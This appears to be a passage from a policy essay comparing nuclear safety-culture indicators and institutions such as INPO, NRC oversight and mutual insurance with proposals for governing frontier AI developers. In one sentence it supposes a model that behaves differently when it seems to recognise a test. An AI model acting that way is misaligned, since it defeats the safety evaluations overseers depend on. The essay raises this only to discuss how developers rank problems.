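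Another falsification case suggests that the NRA has moved further from its predecessor's habits than Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant, has from its own. Chubu was among the companies caught hiding cracks in 2002. In January 2026 the NRA said it would order the company to explain falsified earthquake data in detail and would pause its review of Chubu's application to restart the plant, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster* (2026).

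## Nuclear indicators in proposals for AI developers

Since at least 2023, writers on AI governance have proposed assessing the safety culture of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals cite nuclear sources, while others draw on general research into accidents or resemble nuclear practice without citing it. The origin of an indicator matters because the nuclear evidence covers only what researchers measured at nuclear plants. INPO's 2010 survey found a modest link between workers' answers and plant performance, but that finding doesn't extend to questions that only sound similar to the survey's.

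*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many concern weapons, arms races or international agreements. Safety culture comes up in a newer group of works on domestic regulation. Hatz describes this group as "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks to AI.

### Proposals that cite the nuclear industry

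One of the early proposals, David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), treats the reforms after Three Mile Island as a prototype for developing an industry's safety culture. Manheim argues that audits and standards help companies whose people already care about safety but become box-ticking elsewhere. But the paper mostly explains why AI developers will find the nuclear industry's example hard to follow. People in AI disagree about what the risks are. Most of the harm would come later or fall on others, so staff do not feel it. Other industries build their safety cultures around checklists and drills for present hazards, which suit few AI risks. Manheim suggests relying instead on risk analysis, audits and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

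Manheim also contrasts AI companies with nuclear operators, airlines and hospitals, where everyone understands that work stops if there is a safety problem. This overstates the nuclear industry's record, since the Davis-Besse plant ran for years with clogged filters and a dirty reactor head. The point about routines is stronger, because many nuclear indicators measure whether people follow routines.

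*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends a "questioning attitude", the one trait it takes by name from the NRC, and cites the NRC's 2011 policy statement for it. It cites an American study of the lessons of Fukushima for leadership commitment, personal responsibility and open communication. Other recommendations come from other fields. The proposal for a chief risk officer, for example, is adapted from finance and medicine.

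The paper's use of Chernobyl is less careful. It says that an "inadequately prepared night shift crew" mishandled the test and that a questioning attitude might have prevented the explosion. It does mention the design flaws, and even cites INSAG-7, INSAG's corrected account. The designers, who knew about the flaw in the control rods, would have been a better example.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) borrows more systematically. It proposes that developers be required to show that their systems keep certain risks below an acceptable level, so that regulators do not have to prove danger. This would prevent the shift in the burden of proof that occurred at the NRC before it let Davis-Besse keep running. Developers might also have to show a good safety culture as part of this evidence. The paper quotes the IAEA's definition and describes how the agency's review teams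 observe work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. The teams assess leadership, training, communication, risk procedures, attitudes, reporting systems, staff's understanding of risk, and resources.

Wasil and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require "sufficiently high scores" from an independent assessor. The nuclear industry provides little guidance on where to set a passing score. Neither INSAG nor the consultants at Davis-Besse specified one, and the IAEA guide they cite is about self-assessment. The scores from the 2010 survey were too weakly related to performance to serve as a test.

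*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) extends the idea to a treaty. It cites the IAEA and Manheim in proposing that auditors review developers' risk assessments and emergency procedures, or judge whether those developers have a strong safety culture.

### Papers that draw on general accident research

Several papers from 2026 draw less on the nuclear industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions nuclear power alongside aviation and civil infrastructure. It recommends that auditors look beyond written policies and assess whether a developer has a culture of actively looking for "latent pathogens" and "error traps", meaning hidden weaknesses that could later cause an accident. These terms are associated with the psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in many industries.

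*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People normalise deviance when they get used to a warning sign because nothing bad has followed from it, as staff at Davis-Besse did with rust in the filters. The paper compares people who test AI systems with the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not accurately judge the state of their reactor. Testers cannot verify that whatever makes a system behave well in tests will also make it behave well in use. The paper recommends a safety organisation that has authority to delay or stop a release and is outside the management chain under pressure to ship. INSAG wants something similar at nuclear plants, but the paper also draws on Boeing, so the similarity does not show that the recommendation came from the nuclear industry.

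*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) has a warning for anyone who wants to turn these ideas into a scorecard. It describes culture as a "permitting frame" that makes some actions legitimate, such as a junior operator overruling a senior one when safety demands it, whereas engineers often treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. A company could adopt every trait on a list and still have junior staff who would never dare to overrule a senior colleague.

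According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), audits of how AI organisations manage safety are not common.

### Europe's "healthy risk culture"

The European Union has gone further than these papers by writing indicators of culture into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act or show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

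Under measure 8.3, companies that sign the Code promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", so that the people who manage systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, take a reasoned and balanced approach. The measure gives seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
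- Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
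- The company does not retaliate against anyone who publishes information about systemic risks, or gives it to the authorities, with good reason to believe it.

A nuclear inspector would recognise most of this list, but the measure cites no nuclear source. Its vocabulary is closer to that of banking and corporate audit, where "risk culture" and "tone from the top" are common terms. The resemblance is therefore not enough to show that the list was taken from the nuclear industry.

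The list also resembles the four tests that Northeast Utilities set for Millstone's recovery. Both cover willingness to raise concerns and the company's response to them. None of the seven indicators corresponds to Millstone's hardest test, which was that senior managers recognise and deal with the departments where there is still trouble. A developer could therefore report a good survey average while the team that tests its models is afraid to raise concerns.

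The last indicator also has a gap, because its wording covers people who publish information or go to the authorities but does not mention those who go only to their managers. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, points out that employees naturally try internal channels first. The NRC's 1996 policy on retaliation covered concerns that workers raised with their employer as well as with the regulator.

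The seven indicators are only examples, so a company need not meet all of them. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, lists arrangements that the EU will normally accept as sufficient. Measure 8.3 has no such list and does not specify what survey result would count as healthy. Regulators therefore face much the same difficulty as nuclear assessors did with INSAG's 143 entries.

### Scores for published policies

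The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and a survey of the companies, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. In governance and accountability, the category closest to organisational culture, the best grade was a B and four of the nine companies got an F, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

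In 2025 the Index's criteria for whistleblowing policies included an audit trail for each case, training for staff and investigators, and outside certification of the system. Most of the scores the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave on these three points were zero. Another criterion was explicit protection for employees who report that the company has broken its own safety framework. Nuclear workers need this less, because the important limits on a reactor are in its licence and the law protects anyone who reports a breach, whereas many of an AI developer's safety limits are voluntary commitments.

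*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers, partly on "tone from the top", "risk culture" and "speak-up culture". Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. The higher scores are not very reassuring either. xAI got 50 per cent partly because it might survey employees about "important future developments in AI". Such a survey would collect forecasts and would not reveal whether anyone was afraid to report a problem. Anthropic also got 50 per cent, for compulsory training in information security.

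*Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describes Reason's distinction between what an organisation has, what it does and what it is. Public documents are good evidence of the policies a company has but poor evidence of what it does, so a developer can improve its score by writing better documents without changing its practices. Hendrycks and colleagues call overstating one's commitment to safety "safetywashing".

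### Which traits AI proposals have taken up

The table matches INPO's ten traits with four of the proposals. The matches are approximate. A dash means the trait is not among the proposal's main points about culture.

| INPO trait | Hendrycks and colleagues | Manheim | Wasil and colleagues | EU Code, measure 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Cites the NRC | Cites Three Mile Island | Cites the IAEA | Cites no source |
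| Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility | Companies hire people who care | Attitudes and understanding of risk | – |
| Questioning attitude | Named | – | – | – |
| Safety communication | Open discussion of risks | – | Communication processes | Leaders explain the framework |
| Leadership accountability | Leaders' commitment | Leaders' support | Leaders' commitment, resources | Tone from the top, incentives |
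| Decision-making | Risk officer reviews major decisions | – | Record of past decisions | Unbiased risk assessment |
| Respectful work environment | Diversity of thought | – | – | Staff can challenge decisions |
| Continuous learning | Study of failures and near misses | – | Safety training | – |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff report mistakes and anomalies | Red teaming and audits | Risk management procedures | Company acts on reports |
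| Environment for raising concerns | No fear of retribution | – | Reporting systems | Surveys, channels, policy, no retaliation |
| Work processes | Staged releases | Routines, which suit few AI risks | Operating procedures | – |

Leadership appears in every column. Four of the Code's seven indicators cover the freedom to raise concerns, as do all of the Index's whistleblowing criteria. Both traits are easy to apply to AI developers because every company has leaders and employees. A questioning attitude is named only once, although in the 2010 survey it was among the factors most often linked to plant performance. No published assessment of an AI developer seems to have used INPO's ten traits as a set.

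All four columns include finding and fixing problems, but they mostly cover finding them. The Code covers fixing them under Commitment 9, which is about serious incidents. Companies must report these incidents to the EU's AI Office, analyse their root causes and describe what they have done in response. The initial deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The reports include near misses when they form a pattern that seems connected to the incident.

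A nuclear corrective action program covers faults as small as a dripping valve. A company that investigates thoroughly only after a serious incident learns from very few cases, each of which has already done damage.

### Testing the transfer

To the extent that indicators of safety culture work in nuclear plants, they work because plants keep records of their faults and follow procedures that change slowly, engineers know most of the ways a pump can fail, and assessors can compare one plant with dozens of others. AI developers have only some of these advantages, so each indicator needs to be tested separately.

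Surveys about raising concerns transfer most easily to AI developers, because engineers can report being afraid of their manager without understanding how an AI model works. A developer could adapt the British survey by Siegl and colleagues. Over half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites and several suppliers adopted it in its first year, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026).

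AI developers are harder to compare than nuclear plants because there are so few of them. Suppose the true correlation between survey scores and some measure of safety were −0.3, about the strength that Morrow and colleagues expected at nuclear plants. A study of 63 plants would have roughly a two in three chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. With 15 developers, the most that the Code's drafters expected, the chance would be about one in five. There is also no agreed measure of AI safety. Comparing teams within a company, or its results from one year to the next, would be more informative than ranking developers.

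Employers may also be the wrong people to survey their employees. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, runs its own survey, developed with Coventry University, on how they raise concerns. Because the survey does not compare or rank companies, respondents have no reason to make their employer look better or worse than it is, but it also will not provide a public benchmark.

Only part of the corrective action program transfers to AI developers. A developer probably has good raw records, since software tools date every change, test and bug report, but it is less able to rank problems by seriousness. If a tester notices that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, engineers might disagree about whether this is a curiosity or a reason to distrust every safety test the model has passed. At a nuclear plant, the screening group would know what a faulty part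 was for. Without comparable knowledge of the model, a developer may have a low count of serious open problems only because it ranks problems leniently.

Some related indicators avoid this difficulty. An assessor can check how long reports stay open, whether the people who filed them got an answer, and whether the same flaw returns in the next model. Outside red teams could provide an independent check, as auditors do at a nuclear plant, by showing how many of the flaws they find were already in the staff's records.

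Work processes transfer badly to AI developers, at least if the indicator is whether staff follow the rules, because a developer that can change its own limits can always comply with them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks after crossing an earlier risk threshold. FirstEnergy, by contrast, could not raise the legal limit on leaks at its Davis-Besse nuclear plant when the leak rate rose.

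A company may have good reasons to revise its framework, since the Code requires companies to keep their frameworks up to date and a threshold may turn out to have been badly chosen. A better indicator would be how often a company loosened a limit shortly before or after a model reached it, and whether it wrote down its reasons beforehand. NRC inspectors already look for loosened criteria at nuclear plants.

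A questioning attitude depends on knowing what is normal. An operator investigates a strange gauge reading because he knows roughly what the gauge should show. AI researchers often don't know what to expect, since new models can develop abilities that nobody predicted, and they would get little done if they stopped work at every surprise. One solution, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, is for companies to state before training what capabilities they expect a new system to have. An assessor could then look for cases where the model exceeded the prediction and check whether anyone stopped to investigate why.

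Indicators of leadership that concern conduct need almost no adaptation, because every developer has records of bonuses, promotions, budgets and release dates. In 1991, INSAG asked whether anyone could name a case in which attitude to safety decided a promotion, and the same question could be asked at an AI company. The Code also requires managers to oversee how much money, staff and computing power go to the people responsible for risk. These amounts are easy to count as long as the company does not relabel ordinary product work as safety work.

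### A published policy as evidence

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI published a revised version of its Raising Concerns Policy, which it said protects employees' rights to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy (OpenAI, 2026). Several competitors had disclosed less the year before. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies about their whistleblowing policies, OpenAI supplied links to an earlier version of its policy, xAI replied that its policy was not public because it applied only to its own employees, and Zhipu AI declined to answer.

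An assessor using measure 8.3 could give OpenAI credit for making the policy easy to find, which is half of one indicator. To give credit for the other half, telling workers about the policy every year, the assessor would need internal evidence such as dated messages to staff. The announcement also calls rigorous debate about AI "essential", which is somewhat relevant to the tone that leaders set, but the consultants at Davis-Besse found that people can get a different message from their managers than from a policy.

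For the remaining indicators, the policy contains only promises, so the assessor needs records of what the company has done. To test the promise not to retaliate, the assessor could compare the later pay, performance ratings and departures of everyone who raised a concern in the past two years with those of similar colleagues. To find out whether the company acts on reports, the assessor would need to know how many it received, how long they took to resolve and how many of the people who filed them learned the outcome. A survey could cover employees who never filed a report because they expected trouble.

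In a hypothetical example, a company receives 50 concerns in each of two years under the same published policy. Employees raise 10 of them anonymously in the first year and 30 in the second. The NRC would treat this rise as a possible sign of fear, but someone who had read only the policy wouldn't know about it. The number could also have risen because the company introduced a more convenient anonymous form, so the assessor would still have to talk to people.

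Outsiders would learn more from a table of figures like these than from another revision of the policy. Developers could publish one without revealing who complained or about what, though they might need to combine several years of data where the numbers are very small, to protect the people involved.

### Behaviour and reactors

Defenders of these indicators can reply that the indicators concern how people behave, which has little to do with reactors. Managers in any industry can ignore a warning or punish the person who gave it. The NRC wrote its 2011 policy for hospitals as well as power plants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, has adopted the IAEA's ten-part model of safety culture to assess itself and the companies it oversees, according to a literature review it published. Hatz adds that comparing two technologies can be useful even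 when they differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

The FAA's choice is good evidence that people outside the nuclear industry can use the model, but weaker evidence that it makes them safer. The same review warns that many efforts to change safety culture fail because they lack evidence-based strategies. Aviation is also closer to nuclear power than to AI in that airlines have long experience of how aircraft fail, and everyone agrees that a crash is a disaster. AI developers disagree about which failures would be disasters and how likely they are.

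The IAEA's definition of safety culture requires that safety issues get the attention "warranted by their significance". An assessor can establish that an engineer's warning about a model went unanswered for six months without knowing whether the engineer was right. But to decide whether managers gave the warning the attention it deserved, the assessor also has to know how serious the danger was, and the company's own experts may disagree about that.

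## INPO as a model for an AI industry body

Assessors who can't judge how serious a warning about an AI model is could ask engineers who build similar models at other companies. INPO evaluates nuclear plants similarly, with teams that include staff on loan from other utilities. Several writers want AI developers to create a body like INPO, copying the institution as well as its list of traits. But INPO developed among companies that had little to hide from one another, under a regulator that could close their plants, and AI developers in 2026 work under very different conditions.

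### Proposals that look to INPO

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied industry safety groups in aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They drew four lessons from each industry and turned them into two recommendations for national regulators and five for AI industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They concluded that voluntary initiatives can reduce risk without overburdening companies, because they draw on the companies' expertise and resources.

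Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which they considered voluntary groups key to improving safety. Their study can therefore suggest how a successful group works, but not how often such groups fail. Even INPO's success is hard to separate from the NRC's.

In an October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint. He calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another", nearly the same phrase Rees used for nuclear utilities. Bhardwaj adds that there is also pressure in the opposite direction, because if one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow.

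An AI industry body of any form would need criteria for which failures its members should report. Hatz notes that Ortega, in separate work, recommends that developers set these criteria in advance. That would make it harder for a company to decide after an embarrassing failure that the failure didn't need to be reported.

### Insurance pools

INPO's advice is harder to ignore because insurers use it, and some proposals for AI build on this link. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer. Trout proposes that governments require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual of their own. A developer could not meet this requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Policyholders elect a mutual's board, so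 developers would have some say over how carefully their rivals worked. Trout also thinks a government mandate could protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust law.

Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, traces INPO partly to the shared accident payments under the Price-Anderson Act, but the dates suggest that these payments were not enough to prompt its creation. According to Trout, Congress added them in 1975, and the utilities created INPO and their mutual only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A commercial insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covered the plants' liability before the accident. Reddy credits the pool's engineers with making plants safer through inspections, but they did not prevent the accident. Trout thinks a mutual does better than an ordinary insurer. One reason may be that utilities are more likely to keep in mind premiums they pay every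 year than accident payments they may never owe.

Insurers would find the risk hard to price. Reddy points out that nuclear insurers had fairly stable reactor designs and a record of past incidents to work from, whereas AI systems change quickly and have no record of catastrophes. It may also be hard to prove in court that a model caused the harm if several people acted on its output first. Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to estimate the risk, but argues that they would at least pay attention to rare disasters, which optimistic founders tend to neglect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

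A further problem is the size of the possible losses. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. A mutual whose losses are capped at that amount has no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $20 billion one. Reddy wants the government to cover losses beyond what the industry can pay, which would compensate victims but would not make the insurer more careful about the worst cases.

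### Would AI developers police each other?

Five conditions helped INPO work. An accident at one plant would hurt every utility. There were few utilities, and most had a regional monopoly. The NRC could act when INPO's advice failed, insurers used INPO's findings, and members had few valuable secrets.

An AI developer's failure doesn't always hurt its competitors. Trout expects an AI disaster comparable to Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry and perhaps bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in the field. But a smaller failure may help competitors, because customers can switch to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's failure brings each rival $3 billion in new business but also leads to rules that cost each rival $1 billion. Each rival gains $2 billion and has no financial reason to prevent such failures. If the rules cost each rival $30 billion instead, each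 loses $27 billion and has a financial reason to police the others. Developers might therefore support a body that concentrates on catastrophes but resist one that examines everyday faults, even though INPO has learned a great deal from faults such as generator failures.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide failures. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both began to come out. Other plant owners then pressed the two companies to settle.

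The AI industry easily meets the condition of having few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that international governance could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest, and INPO has 22 members. But AI developers lack the regional monopolies that utilities had. A utility that closed a reactor for a week of extra inspections lost a week's sales but kept its customers, whereas an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival for good. A writer who posts as Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes Anthropic as explaining that it dropped a safety guarantee because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition would not necessarily destroy a body like INPO, which has survived its arrival in parts of the American electricity market. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, so utilities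 have less to gain from being first with something new than AI developers do.

An American body would also have no power over developers in China, though a disaster there could harm its members, just as Chernobyl and Fukushima harmed American utilities. The nuclear industry has WANO to address this problem, and AI has no equivalent.

No American agency has the NRC's power over AI developers. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that companies take part voluntarily. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government cannot block a release under the order. The lack of a regulator with that power is probably the most serious gap in the comparison with INPO. INPO warned the owner of Peach Bottom for 27 months, and little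 changed until the NRC closed the plant. An AI body whose warnings were ignored would have no such regulator to turn to in the United States. The European Commission, which can now enforce the AI Act, might play part of that role for companies that sell in Europe.

Insurance does not yet give an AI industry body leverage over developers either. Trout found that companies had begun to sell AI insurance by 2025, but only for small and medium-sized accidents involving AI products. Unlike a utility, a developer in dispute with its industry body would not risk losing catastrophe cover.

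Secrecy among AI developers would be a problem for an industry body that staffed its visits the way INPO does. INPO has about 300 employees and some 60 people on loan from the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society. An engineer who visits another utility's plant may learn a better way to maintain a pump, and the host loses nothing. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn research methods that would be very valuable to OpenAI.

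An AI industry body would also hold secrets that governments need to protect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) warns that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The body's findings could also be sensitive, for example if they showed that a model was unusually good at cyberattacks. At present, outside evaluators get access at the company's discretion, for one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

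A body could avoid some of this by employing its own inspectors and borrowing people only for work that reveals few trade secrets. Visitors could ask who has the authority to stop a release, how long problem reports stay open and whether junior staff disagree with managers in meetings. INPO's teams look at much the same things, and these questions don't require access to a model's design. But visitors would have to understand a warning to judge whether managers took it seriously, and the warning might concern an unannounced model.

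### The rival model from finance

The proposal with the most support from AI companies in 2026 is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), not INPO. FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It can fine brokers and expel them from the business. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants its board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

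Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Testing would be voluntary at first, but would become mandatory for releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

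Mark's proposal, also from 2026, uses the same financial model and gives more detail on how to run it. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency approves. Companies would lend research and safety staff to committees that write the audit rules, much as utilities lend people to INPO. Mark admits that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying and that a formal public process would be an improvement.

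A body of this kind would deal with two of the conditions that AI developers fail to meet. Once membership was compulsory, a careful company would no longer lose business to rivals that skipped the tests, and the supervising agency could step in when peer pressure failed. But the body in Hassabis's plan would examine models, whereas INPO examines how people run a plant. A model could pass every test while the company that made it punished employees for reporting problems. The tests also assess a model at one moment, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that this works badly for systems that change afterwards. In the nuclear industry, the NRC reviews reactor designs and INPO evaluates the organisations that operate the reactors. An AI industry body could likewise evaluate how developers are run, alongside a body that tests models.

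Critics doubt that companies should have so much influence over their own oversight. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The accusation applies more strongly to a body that can keep products off the market than to one like INPO, which does not decide who may build a reactor. Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the public interest needs stronger protection than the industry can provide.

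The Council on Foreign Relations compares the funding arrangement with that of credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It wants only neutral sources to fund defining what counts as "safe". INPO would not meet this standard, because its members fund it and their executives sit on its board. That is tolerable in the nuclear industry because the NRC writes its own rules.

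Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. No such body seems to have started work by early December.

### What existed by December 2026

AI developers have two arrangements that cover parts of INPO's work. One is the Frontier Model Forum, whose tasks are to identify good practices, advance research and help companies, governments and others share information. According to its website, the Forum has separate programs on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security, and on companies' safety frameworks. Trout sees it as a possible beginning but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

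The other arrangement is a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Officials from the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) lists the six companies' commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

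| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant | Developers that choose to join | Six companies |
| Who examines them | INPO staff and peers, about every two years | Nobody, under its stated tasks | An auditor that each company hires |
| Standard | The same written objectives for every plant | Good practices, without enforcement | Each company's own internal standards |
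| Rating | 1 to 5, given to the chief executive | None | None announced |
| If a company ignores criticism | INPO goes to the board; insurance is at risk | No stated penalty | No penalty, since the commitments are voluntary |

The White House commitments cover a company's internal checks and an outside reviewer, two of the four layers of industry oversight that INSAG described in 2017. They don't include review by other developers, so nobody with experience running a similar company visits to compare its habits with those elsewhere.

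Separate auditors also make comparison difficult. If six auditors use six standards, a good report on one company may only mean that its auditor's standard was low. An auditor who finds a serious weakness at one company may be bound by contract not to warn the others, while INPO would send the lesson to every plant. The companies have no deadline for finishing the audits, so any of them could meet its December commitment just by signing a contract with an auditor.

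The government could still build on these commitments. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force had told developers to report incidents. If somebody sent these reports to every developer with the trade secrets removed, the industry would have a version of INPO's exchange of operating experience. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described the White House's voluntary approach as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but said it left questions open. The government could answer one of them by requiring the auditors to use a common standard.

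### AI companies and the safety of reactors

AI companies' demand for electricity is putting pressure on the nuclear industry. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that this demand is weakening nuclear regulation. They write that AI companies hope to get 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so the timetable is unrealistic unless somebody cuts corners.

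Guerra and Khlaaf describe pressure on regulators to relax long-standing radiation limits and license new designs too quickly. They also warn that AI companies' investments in the nuclear firms that will power their data centres could create conflicts of interest and compromise the safety culture of licence holders.

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor, which sells about $960,000 of electricity a day, is the only power supply for a data centre that earns $10 billion a year (an invented figure). Each day of shutdown then costs the data centre about $27 million, nearly 30 times the value of the electricity. If the data centre's owner also owns part of the nuclear company, managers who want to stop the reactor to examine a suspicious pipe may face far more resistance than they would at an ordinary utility. A grid connection would remove much of this pressure, and an investor with so much at stake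 also has good reason to fear an accident. Inspection results and staff surveys from before and after such investments would show whether the pressure to keep running or the fear of an accident has the stronger effect.

Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using AI to write licensing documents. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety and explain why it is safe, which a generated document does not achieve. Companies that favour the practice say engineers will review the drafts. That helps only if the reviewers work through the reasoning themselves, and people using AI to save time may be tempted to skip that work.

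The nuclear industry does not seem to have replied directly to the report. Its supporters mostly argue that AI will help to meet an urgent need. In Nuclear Engineering International, Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that AI and partners such as the start-up Atomic Canyon could help the industry "unleash American energy". This is an argument for speed and does not address safety culture. The NRC's chairman has come closer to answering the concern by citing the industry's strong safety culture to defend fewer inspections, but Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the new investments may weaken that culture.

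New reactor companies can also accept more scrutiny than the law requires. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).
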